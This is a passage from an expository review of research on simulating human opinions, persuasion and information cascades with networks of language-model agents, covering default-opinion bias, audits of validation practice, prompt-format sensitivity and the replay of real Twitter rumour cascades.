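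Predicting an average effect is easier than predicting one person's decision, because some individual errors cancel out. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments and compared 469 simulated effects with the real ones. The simulated and real effects were strongly correlated, including for studies published after GPT-4's training data ended, and the predictions were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

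Simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 4 points and a simulation predicts 5, 10 and 20, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4's predictions were systematically too large. Park and colleagues likewise found a correlation of 0.92 across five experiments with their best simulations, but the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times the real one. The narrow spread of simulated answers explains only part of the excess. Effect sizes are measured in standard deviations, so a spread 70% as wide as the real one would inflate them by a factor of 1.4, far less than the 8.2 for simulations from demographic details.

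If the simulations always inflated effects by the same factor, a modeller could divide the results by it, but five experiments are too few to establish such a factor. In the experiment with the smallest effect, real participants showed no significant difference between the groups, while simulations based on demographic details produced a significant effect in one direction and simulations based on survey answers produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

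Effects that differ between groups or circumstances are harder to predict. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. An operator would need to predict an interaction to know whether a message would persuade young conservatives but offend older ones. A simulation can also look more accurate than it is if the model's training data included the published research. Peng and colleagues' copies showed a strong tendency to stick with a default option in a classic experiment, but not in a new experiment testing the same tendency.

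Training on human responses may reduce some of these errors. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and the best model's predictions for new studies matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely. This does not show that the model would estimate the size of a persuasion effect correctly, a point *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes in its title. For now, a modeller should take the size of the effect from experiments on people and use language models, at most, to suggest which messages are likely to have larger effects. They are imperfect even for that. When Ashokkumar and colleagues examined 15 megastudies, large experiments that typically compare many treatments for the same outcome, GPT-4's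 correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

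## How simulated people behave when they influence each other

When simulated people reply to one another, each agent's output becomes another agent's input, so errors that look small in a single answer can accumulate. Researchers have studied these exchanges in pairs, small groups and networks of up to 1,000 agents, and have compared some of them with conversations between real people.

### Early experiments: agreement on the facts

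In an early experiment, *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to play ten people. Each agent had a persona and an initial opinion, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), on one of 15 claims known to be true or false, such as the claim that global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it, and separate software converted the reaction into a number.

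Opinions started with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. They ended at an average of −1.33 (standard deviation 0.60) when the claim was false, and +0.52 (standard deviation 0.66) when it was true. The groups therefore moved towards accurate beliefs, and moved further when the claim was false. Chuang and colleagues suspected that this difference arose because developers train models harder to refute false claims than to endorse true ones.

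In one run, all ten agents started out strongly convinced that global warming was a hoax, but they ended up rejecting that claim, at −1.3. No agent had held that view at the start, so it must have come from the language model. A control condition supports this, because agents who never communicated and only answered the same question ten times also tended to move towards the truth. Wide disagreement lasted only when the prompt told agents to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs, an instruction that largely dictates the outcome.

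### Why a shared opinion can look like social influence

A language model usually has a default opinion on an issue, meaning the position it expresses when no persona specifies one. Most simulations use a single model for every agent, so all the agents tend toward the same default opinion. They can therefore come to agree even if they have no effect on one another.

Suppose two agents start with opinions of −0.8 and +0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. The table shows two possible rules for how those opinions change.

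| Rule in each round | Gap at the start | Gap after five rounds | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent moves 10% of the way towards the other | 1.6 | 0.52 | −0.26 and +0.26 |
| Each agent ignores the other and moves 20% of the way towards a default opinion of +0.6 | 1.6 | 0.52 | +0.14 and +0.67 |

The gap shrinks by a fifth in every round under both rules, so a researcher who tracks only disagreement can't tell which rule the agents follow. Here the researcher could tell from the average opinion, which stays at 0 under the first rule and rises to 0.40 under the second. But if the default opinion were 0, the final opinions would be identical too. The researcher would then need to run the simulation from other starting points, or compare it with a control in which agents receive no messages.

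### Fitting opinion equations to conversations

Running many simulations from different starting points allows researchers to estimate how strongly each influence acts. They convert every message into a number, then choose the weights that best predict each agent's next opinion. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, compared several equations, including one of this form:

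next opinion = a × current opinion + b × neighbours' average + c × first opinion + d × default opinion

The four weights add up to 1. Without the last term, this is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which people keep giving some weight to their initial opinions. The researchers put 30 agents on random networks to discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control. The table gives the range of weights across the three topics.

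| Model | Current opinion | Neighbours | First opinion | Default opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.004–0.04 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.26–0.31 |
| Qwen3 | 0.61–0.70 | 0.05–0.17 | 0–0.004 | 0.20–0.27 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.015 | 0.17–0.37 |

The weight on the current opinion mainly determines how fast opinions change, while the other three determine where they end up. For Llama 3.1 on climate change, the default opinion was +0.68. According to the fitted equation, a group that started unanimously at −1 would settle at +0.57, and one that started at +1 would settle at +0.70, so the researcher's choice of starting opinions would hardly matter.

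On runs not used for fitting, including the default opinion reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81–88% for Llama 3.1 and 56–66% for Qwen3. For Gemma 3, it improved predictions on two topics but made them slightly worse on climate change. Including attachment to first opinions barely improved the predictions, and in several cases equations without influence from neighbours predicted best. Probine and colleagues warn that the default-opinion term may also capture effects of the prompts and of the software that scored the messages.

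Another study, by He and colleagues, found a better fit with the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, according to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), which also explains how to test this. Under that rule, opinions can never leave the range in which they started, because each new opinion is an average of earlier ones. Opinions in some model families stayed within the range, but those in others left it, so the disagreement between studies may partly reflect the choice of model.

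Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, studied pairs of agents who exchanged arguments for five rounds. They used six models and 12 topics, and worded each statement positively and negatively, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". A model with a default opinion should agree with one and disagree with the other, while a model with a habit of agreeing will tend to accept both. The researchers could therefore estimate separately the effects of the default opinion, the habit of agreeing and the other agent's influence.

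In all six models, the default opinion explained more of the opinion change than any other single factor. For GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the other agent tended to have a larger estimated effect than the default opinion. But agents using these two models changed their opinions least, so this result partly reflects a weak pull toward the default opinion rather than strong social influence. For Llama 3.1, the tendency to agree had about as much influence as either the default opinion or the other agent.

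Brockers and colleagues also trained versions of another model, Mixtral, on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement, and the default opinions shifted accordingly. When the researchers assigned agents the most dismissive opinion, only the version trained on dismissive messages was drawn to a dismissive position. Training may therefore give a simulated population a variety of views that prompts alone cannot sustain.

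### Newer models with and without discussion

A control without discussion separates influence from default opinions more directly. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent answered six survey questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from −1 to +1. In the control, agents answered the same survey repeatedly but did not write or read statements.

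The standard deviation of opinions was 0.47 at the start. The last two columns show the apparent effect of discussion, measured from the start of the run, and its effect relative to the control.

| Model | After discussion | Without discussion | Change from start | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
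| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.31 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.35 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.39 | −0.08 |

In every model, agents were closer together after discussion than before, but the control is needed to tell how much of that change discussion caused. Discussion made almost no difference for Claude Opus 5, whose agents converged just as much on their own, and it preserved some disagreement for Claude Sonnet 5, whose agents converged more on their own. For GPT-4.1, a before-and-after comparison shows only half the effect of discussion, because its agents moved apart when left alone.

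The researchers also tried personas with firm commitments, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity. Without discussion, all agents stayed on their assigned side in each of the five models tested. With discussion, all agents played by GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.7 Flash still stayed, but only 60% of those played by Claude Opus 5 did. Here the other agents had an effect, and its size depended on the model. A researcher who simulated a polarised public with Claude Opus 5 might conclude that conversation overcomes polarisation, while one who used GPT-4.1 might conclude that it does not.

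The models ranked in a similar order on a second issue, a four-day working week. However, each result comes from only three to five runs. The control also removes both writing and reading, so some of the differences could come from agents putting their own views into words.

### How real groups compare

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of simulated people with real ones. The researchers recruited Americans to discuss 107 controversial topics and analysed 697 groups of four. Each participant privately rated a statement on a six-point scale, then talked with the other three members in turn, writing a short public post before each four-minute chat. Afterwards, participants rated the statement again. The researchers then simulated the discussions, giving each participant's simulated copy that person's demographic details, initial opinion, reasons and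 first post.

| Change in standard deviation within groups | Public posts | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 trained on other groups' discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The simulated groups' private opinions converged more than three times as much as those of real groups. For example, one participant thought the mainstream news was biased and owned by billionaires, and still thought so at the end of the discussion. The participant's simulated copy said it had changed its mind and moved from one end of the scale to the other. Training on real discussions removed most of the excess convergence, but it didn't make the copies' individual changes of opinion fully realistic.

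Both people and agents tended to move towards their first partner's opinion, but the agents did so more strongly than people. Chuang and colleagues interpret this as excessive sensitivity to partners. Agents could also produce this pattern by moving towards a moderate default opinion. An agent at one end of the scale usually has a partner closer to the middle, so moving towards the default would look like following the partner.

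Conversations between people and language models also suggest that people's opinions are harder to change than the positions models state. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), ordinary conversations barely shifted people's opinions, while the models' stated positions moved by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, mostly towards neutral.

*Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) cites evidence that people's attachment to their own first opinions, rather than a lack of discussion, is usually what prevents consensus. Experiments have supported the Friedkin–Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017). Noah Friedkin, who co-developed the model, and Francesco Bullo consider it the only model of its kind that researchers have tested in a consistent series of experiments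 on people, according to *Countering Election Sway* (2025).

The one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues fits a Friedkin–Johnsen model in which real people give their first opinion a weight of about 0.2 per week, though this is a rough estimate.

| Weight | People, per week | Agents, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own first opinion | About 0.2 | 0–0.04 |
| Default opinion shared by everyone | 0 by assumption | 0.17–0.37 |

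A simulation step doesn't correspond to a fixed period of real time, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The human estimate is also indirect, since friends may have helped pull participants back. But the relative weights in the second column don't depend on the length of a step. In every estimate by Probine and colleagues, the default opinion had at least seven times the weight of the first opinion.

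### Cascades among 1,000 agents

Sharing a post is a simpler decision than changing an opinion, and it may be easier to predict. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 agents, all using a small Mistral model. The prompt described a user who wants to maximise engagement, showed a political post and stated how many of the user's contacts supported it. The agent then answered yes or no on whether to share the post. Agents had no memory, but the program asked them again whenever more of their contacts had shared the post.

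The researchers chose the first sharers, or seeds, at random, and called a cascade global if it reached at least half of the agents. The share of seeds required depended on both the network and the post:

| Network | Average contacts | Seeds needed for a global cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse random | 2 | About 3% for a post on gun rights; spread of the other three grew gradually with the number of seeds |
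| Denser random | 5 | 6–21%, depending on the post |
| Network with hubs | About 6 | 6–15%, depending on the post |

The gun-rights post spread easily on the sparse network because agents with few contacts would often share it after just one contact had. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the agent also shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% of the time for the two posts on migration and the one on defunding the police.

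Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as the proportion of them who had shared it. When two out of ten contacts had shared a post, agents almost never did, but when 20 out of 100 had, agents shared it with a probability between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts typically became more likely than not to share a post once six or seven of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed between 12 and 18 to have shared it.

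Baumann and Starnini predicted the cascades in three steps:

1. They queried a single agent 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers, and recorded how often it said yes.
2. They calculated the chance that an agent would have shared by the time a given number of its contacts had. If the chance is 10% after the first contact shares and 30% after the second, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%.
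3. They entered these probabilities into standard equations for cascades on networks.

The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the share of seeds at which most cascades became global. This accuracy depended on measuring how an agent's number of contacts affected its response. When the researchers used the same average response for all agents, the predicted reach on the network with hubs was wrong by an average of 17–38 percentage points. On the sparse network, this shortcut failed to predict the global cascade of the gun-rights post.

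Some of this success follows from the design, because agents without memories who see only two numbers can't respond to anything else. Real users differ in personality, remember earlier posts and notice who shared them. The evidence on how people's behaviour depends on their number of contacts is also mixed. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype in which the proportion of a person's contacts who had to adopt before that person did, did not seem to depend on how many contacts the person had. On Twitter, highly connected users were less likely to share any given message, apparently because more messages competed for their attention. The seed percentages therefore describe one model's behaviour, not how many fake accounts an operator would need on a real platform.

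### A simulation built from real users

Agents with more realistic profiles might behave more like people. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) used Twitter data from the 2022 Italian election to set the political leanings, activity and typical toxicity of 100 agents. The agents discussed immigration, nuclear energy, civil rights and a state income scheme for 21 simulated days on the Y Social platform. The researchers varied the language model, the initial network and the feed, and ran each combination ten times.

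The agents wrote coherent posts and formed what the researchers consider a realistic network, although they almost never unfollowed anyone. The share of replies that went to supporters of the same coalition also resembled the real data in many runs, with a median correlation of 0.85 in one of the better configurations. But this comparison involved only four coalitions, and a correlation based on four points has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. About 91% of the correlations were below that threshold. The match was weaker for replies between coalitions.

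The agents' tone was less realistic. Their posts varied less in tone and toxicity than real ones, even though the researchers used uncensored models. In the real data, toxicity towards fellow supporters was similar across coalitions, but the simulation did not reproduce this. At least 97% of the correlations for toxicity were not significant. Composta and colleagues compared the simulation with the dataset they had used to create the agents, so held-out data would have been a harder test.

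Opinions drifted towards neutral, broadly as they did in a Friedkin–Johnsen model run alongside, but often in sudden jumps. Changing the language model, the network or the feed made no significant difference. Perhaps three weeks was too short for such changes to matter. But a simulation that hardly responds when a random feed replaces one based on popularity is a poor tool for testing interventions, because a finding of "no effect" could reflect the simulation's insensitivity.

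### Default opinions in a simulated campaign

The pull of a default opinion is especially misleading in simulations of persuasion, because it has the same mathematical form as a propaganda source that every agent hears and that never changes its position. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 runs with four models, 55 policy statements and networks of 18 to 42 agents. When one agent tried to persuade the others, average opinion usually moved away from the model's default and towards the persuader. When two persuaders argued for opposite sides, opinions ended much closer to the default. A simulation used to predict which of two campaigns would win might therefore mainly show which side is closer to the language model's default.

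Subtracting the results of a run with no campaign removes the drift toward the agents' default opinion, but the campaign's estimated effect still depends on how much weight agents give that default. For example, if agents give a default opinion of +0.6 a weight of 0.25 and a campaign a weight of 0.01, a campaign for +1 would shift opinion by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale relative to the control, and one for −1 would shift it by 3.1 points. If the default opinion had a weight of 0.05 instead, both shifts would be more than four times as large.

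When agents represent AI accounts instead of people, the simulation should include the tendencies they share. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment that mixed people and language-model agents in different proportions. A few agents helped people reach a consensus of their own, an intermediate proportion disrupted agreement, and a high proportion restored it around the agents' preferred expressions. The agents were influential partly because they started with similar ways of describing things and rarely changed them. People at first resisted expressions from partners they believed to be AI, but gradually conformed.

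## Audits of the field: design flaws and sensitivity to small changes

Researchers found the faults described so far, such as default opinions and excessive agreement, in particular experiments. Two groups have audited the published literature on LLM simulations to find out how common such faults are. Another group changed small details of its own simulations to see whether the results changed.

### How modellers check their work

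Larooij and Törnberg searched a database of research papers in March 2025, followed up references, and kept 35 papers that used interacting language-model agents to reproduce human social behaviour. They found five kinds of validation, and some papers used more than one as a main method.

| Kind of validation | Example | Papers using it as a main method |
|---|---|---|
| Human or human-like judgement | Crowdworkers or another language model rate how believable the agents are | 12 |
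| Well-known social patterns | Fake political news spreads faster than other fake news | 14 |
| Similar models | The output resembles that of an earlier simulation | 2 |
| Human data | Simulated posts and reshares match those on Twitter | 12 |
| Internal consistency | The result survives a change in parameters | 1 |

Fifteen of the 35 papers relied entirely on subjective assessments, such as whether the agents seemed believable. This is weak evidence, because people are poor at telling generated text from human text. Statistical comparisons show that language models write longer, more polite and more articulate messages than people do.

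Larooij and Törnberg judged the papers by three requirements. The evidence should concern the outcome or mechanism the model is meant to inform, it should come from human data or experiments, and the result should hold across repeated runs and, where feasible, changes to important parameters. Papers that used real data often failed the first requirement. For example, a simulation meant to show how a feed algorithm affects users needs evidence about what users share and how they respond to what they see. Showing that the simulated posts sound authentic gives it little support.

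Most of the papers reported only one run, probably in part because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimated the cost of simulating 100 agents that each interact ten times per step for 100 steps. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. Testing ten values of each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. They give the second figure as half a million dollars, but their price per run implies $100,000.

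They concluded that language models may have made the old problem of validation worse. LLM simulations are often less transparent than Schelling's model and fit data less closely than a statistical model. One person classified all 35 papers, so some of the classifications may be debatable.

### Six principles and 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) covers much more of the literature, with 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six principles, which the researchers drew up after a pilot review of 39 papers. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each principle, excluding studies that reported too little to judge.

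| Principle | Requirement | All studies | Studies of opinion and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | 85.4 | 81.6 |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to totals that the researcher supplies | 92.6 | 99.5 |
| Memory | Agents retain what happened in earlier rounds | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7 | 47.4 |
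| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7 | 30.4 |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with human data, not just with a theory | 36.1 | 42.2 |

In the audit, 91.1% of studies broke at least one principle, and only 14 (2.4%) clearly met all six. A high failure rate is not surprising with six principles to meet, and breaking one doesn't make a study worthless. The rates for each principle are more informative. Modellers usually give their agents different personalities, conversations and memories, but often fail to keep the expected answer out of the prompt. Among studies of persuasion and debate, only about 6% met the minimal-control principle.

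That principle is also the hardest to judge. Six language models read the prompts, and a study failed if at least three of them found steering. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28% of studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%. In a check on 33 simulations, the models agreed only moderately with human judges (average kappa of 0.49), partly because they often mistook ordinary personality descriptions for steering. But many papers did not publish their full prompts, which may have hidden further violations.

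### What happened when one instruction was removed

The PIMMUR team also repeated five published experiments after correcting their designs. One was a 2024 simulation of fake news in which two agents start with a false story. In each round, agents talk to randomly chosen others, reflect on what they have heard and decide whether to believe it. In the original version, the prompt told agents to favour information that fits their existing beliefs, as humans tend to do. The agents appeared to show this tendency, and belief in the story spread widely.

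On average, 56% of agents believed the story with this instruction and 33% without it, a difference of 23 points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1). A gap of 16 points remained when the team rephrased the prompts, so the result did not depend on one particular wording. In their reasoning, agents given the instruction repeated it word for word and endorsed the story, while agents without it often asked for independent verification or drew on the model's own knowledge. When the story was a false scientific claim, nearly every run ended with all agents disbelieving it within five rounds.

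The instruction clearly caused much of the spread, but the corrected simulation is not necessarily more realistic, because a real public would probably not reject every false scientific claim so quickly. Removing the instruction may only have exposed the model's default opinion. People have confirmation bias, so a modeller can reasonably include it in the prompt, but it is then an assumption of the simulation, not a finding. The PIMMUR principles allow this when the study is about the effects of that trait.

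Three of the other results also weakened or disappeared:

- Groups of three agents settled into a consistent pattern of friends and enemies 61% of the time in the original design, but 34% of the time when the prompt no longer gave away the theory behind the experiment.
- Agents followed the majority less when they had to work out its opinion from a discussion.
- Messages passed along a chain of 15 agents lost their meaning faster without an instruction to be accurate.

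The remaining result, that a few agents become highly connected hubs, held when agents chose friends through conversation instead of from a list showing how many friends everyone had. A flawed design can therefore produce a sound result, but confirming this requires repeating the experiment without the flaw.

### Models that recognise the experiment

In the original friendship experiment, agents often explained their choices by citing the relevant psychological theory, Fritz Heider's balance theory, which they had presumably learned about in training. To see how often models could recognize an experiment, the PIMMUR team showed six recent models the instructions from the published studies and asked them to infer what each study was simulating and what result the researchers expected. The models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases.

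In the pilot review, older models such as GPT-4o had done so in 50.8% of cases. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the increase to more capable models' greater knowledge of social science and better ability to infer a researcher's purpose. The pilot used a smaller set of papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of studies. A model that can name an experiment when asked may not think about it while playing a character, though the friendship experiment shows that agents sometimes do. Human participants can have the same problem. In a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne, the expected effect appeared only among people who could state the hypothesis.

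Training data can also contaminate a simulation without the model recognising anything. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model trained on published research may simply reproduce its findings (data leakage). This makes it particularly unreliable to validate a simulation against well-known social patterns, the most common main validation method in their review. If simulated fake news spreads in the way earlier studies reported, the agents may have behaved like people, or the model may have learned what usually happens in such studies. Held-out data for an LLM simulation must be absent from the language model's training data as well as from calibration, which in practice usually means using events from after the model's training ended.

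### One persona in three formats

Even a sound design involves choices that seem too trivial to report. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested several such choices with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

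Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour. The researchers wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Switching from the paragraph to the list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. A fuller study from October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found a 75-point fall for GPT-5.2, from 98% to 23%. The table gives the October results in percentage points.

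| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona from paragraph to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona from paragraph to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Description of the game (largest difference) | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the agent's memory (largest difference) | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The format of the memory hardly mattered, and even the 13.8-point difference for Gemini was not statistically significant. The format of the persona mattered much more, which a researcher could not easily have predicted.

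For GPT-5.2, at least, the effect seems to have come from the list's layout rather than its wording, which was slightly shorter than the paragraph's. The table used the same phrases as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about as much when given the table as when given the paragraph.

Interaction between agents can enlarge or hide the effect of a formatting choice, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the problem. When GPT-5.2 played against four fixed strategies, switching from the paragraph to the table changed cooperation by an average of 59 points, while switching to the list changed it by only 27. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, switching to the table barely changed cooperation, while switching to the list changed it enormously. Agents with the table exploited an opponent that always cooperated, but they cooperated with each other.

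### Formatting and echo chambers

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation posted, reposted and replied for 15 rounds. They measured how often agents interacted with others on their own side. In the May study, using GPT-5.2:

- Connecting like-minded agents slightly more often at the start raised the share of interactions within the same side from 46% to 54%.
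- In other networks, giving supporters of regulation the best-connected positions produced a share of 76%, compared with 69% when opponents held them.
- Showing agents ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share from 54% to 57%.
- Changing how often agents were active, or how many rounds they remembered, had no significant effect.

An echo chamber ought to depend on who is connected to whom, so the first two results help researchers identify where a claim about echo chambers applies. It should not depend on whether personas are written in bullet points or prose, but in the October study, switching from bullet points to prose lowered GPT-5.2's stance assortativity by 0.19. This measure runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when agents interact with their own side more than chance would predict. The formatting change had a larger effect than the social condition under study, since going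 from the least to the most like-minded starting network raised assortativity by only 0.145 in the May study. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the same formatting change made almost no difference.

The two studies also disagree, which suggests that audits of simulations need replication. In the October study, the number of posts shown no longer had a significant effect with GPT-5.2, but how often agents were active now did. The October study used a more sensitive statistical test, which may explain why it detected an effect of activity but does not explain why the estimated effect of showing more posts fell from 2.6 percentage points to 0.6.

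### Matching claims to evidence

Ye and colleagues propose requiring stronger tests for stronger claims, rather than abandoning LLM simulations. They distinguish three levels of claim. An exploratory claim is about what might happen, for instance that coordinated AI accounts could make a fringe opinion look popular. The researcher should at least show that the result doesn't come from a single prompt, run or model. A claim about mechanism is about why something happens, for instance that people need to hear an opinion from several sources. This requires varying the agents, their memories, the rules of interaction and the network. A policy claim, such as that labelling AI accounts would halve their influence, needs the most testing, because readers may take it as a forecast.

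In their audit procedure, before seeing any results, the researcher states the claim, lists the changes to test, explains which of them should matter in a real society, and decides how large a change in the outcome would undermine the claim. The claim then receives one of four verdicts: robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. The claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate reliably was sensitive to implementation. The claim that echo chambers form was limited in scope in May but inconclusive in October, because the researchers had not specified how much sorting counts as an echo chamber.

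One objection is that experiments on people are also sensitive to design. Survey answers can change with the wording or order of the questions, and different samples give different results. Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have developed ways to deal with this, such as repeating an analysis under every reasonable set of choices, and that LLM simulation needs its own. Researchers also learn something about people when people respond differently to two versions of a question, but when GPT-5.2 responds differently to a list and a paragraph, they learn something about GPT-5.2 instead.

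### The case for using simulations now

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the five main problems are tractable: too little variety, misrepresentation of particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like answers that come from non-human processes, and failure in unfamiliar situations. It illustrates the lack of variety with a game where two players each choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player whose number is exactly one below the opponent's gets 20 extra points. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

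Their proposed remedies include putting interviews with real people into the prompt, training models on social science data, and having a model predict a person's behaviour as an expert would instead of playing the person. They think researchers can already use simulations cautiously in pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities may matter more than avoiding false positives. A team with ten ideas about how AI accounts might manipulate a discussion could use a simulation to choose two for an experiment with people. If the simulation is wrong, the team wastes an experiment, but nobody bases a policy on the mistake.

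Larooij and Törnberg also see early exploration as a promising use, so the disagreement is mostly about what simulations will be able to do later. The best results that Anthis and colleagues cite, such as GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments and the agents based on two-hour interviews, involve people responding on their own. These results show that language models contain useful information about human behaviour, but they don't resolve the criticisms of simulations in which agents influence one another.

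### Flaws that better models could cure or worsen

More careful work can fix several of these flaws. Researchers can delete steering instructions, publish their prompts, try several formats and models, and run each version many times. Cheaper models make this work more affordable. Richer personas may add variety, although Choi and colleagues' survey comparisons suggest that models can fail to use the most relevant parts of a profile.

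Training on real behaviour can help, but unevenly. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) trained a small Llama model on political posts and replies from very active users of X. The correlation between the sentiment of generated and real replies rose from 0.39 to 0.59 in English, and from 0.07 to only 0.25 in German. The researchers had collected 17.8 million English replies and 185,000 German ones, which may partly explain the gap. They recommend measuring a model's realism in the setting where it was trained before relying on a simulation.

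Greater capability could make other flaws worse. Models with more knowledge of social science will probably recognise more experiments, and those with more factual knowledge will be harder to mislead. A simulated public could then become more resistant to misinformation with every new model while the real public stayed the same. The PIMMUR team suggests using models trained only on old texts, which would contain nothing about later experiments, but texts written up to 1950 would also contain nothing about social media.

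Training models to be good assistants creates a similar conflict. Anthis and colleagues note that it can make models unrealistically agreeable and suppress human biases that a simulation needs. Developers may reduce flattery because users dislike it, but they have little commercial reason to make an assistant as prejudiced or stubborn as some of the people it might simulate.

Sensitivity to format is harder to predict. The four models that Ye and colleagues tested responded very differently to the same changes, and the results give no reason to expect that newer models will be less sensitive, so modellers will have to repeat the test whenever they switch models.

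## Replaying real cascades and real crises

A simulation can be wrong about people even if its results hold under every change of prompt and model. One way to test the whole simulation is to replay a past event. Researchers choose a post whose spread was recorded, create an agent for each user who took part, and copy the follow links between them. They then have the original poster's agent publish the post, run the simulation, and compare the simulated cascade with the real one, usually by size, depth and maximum breadth over time.

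### Measuring the error

A common measure is the normalised root-mean-square error. To calculate it, square the difference between the simulated and real values at each moment, average the squares, take the square root and divide by the final real value. Suppose researchers count the reshares of a rumour every half hour:

| Minutes after the post | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reshares | 20 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
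| Simulated reshares | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Difference | 10 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

The error is

√((10² + 30² + 40² + 30²)/4) / 100 = 29.6/100 ≈ 30%.

An error of 30% is hard to judge without knowing how simpler methods would have done. A simulation in which nobody reshared the rumour would have an error of 74%, while a straight line from zero to the correct final count would have an error of 9% without modelling people at all. Any method that starts with information about the final count therefore has a large advantage.

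### Rumours on Twitter

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replayed 198 rumours from Twitter15 and Twitter16, two datasets built for rumour-detection research. Each cascade involved between 100 and 700 users. The researchers downloaded the users' profiles, follow lists and some of their posts from the previous three days, and had GPT-3.5 write a fuller persona for each user. A small Llama model then played the users for 50 steps, which represented the first 150 minutes after the original post. Other posts from the hour before the original competed with it for the agents' attention.

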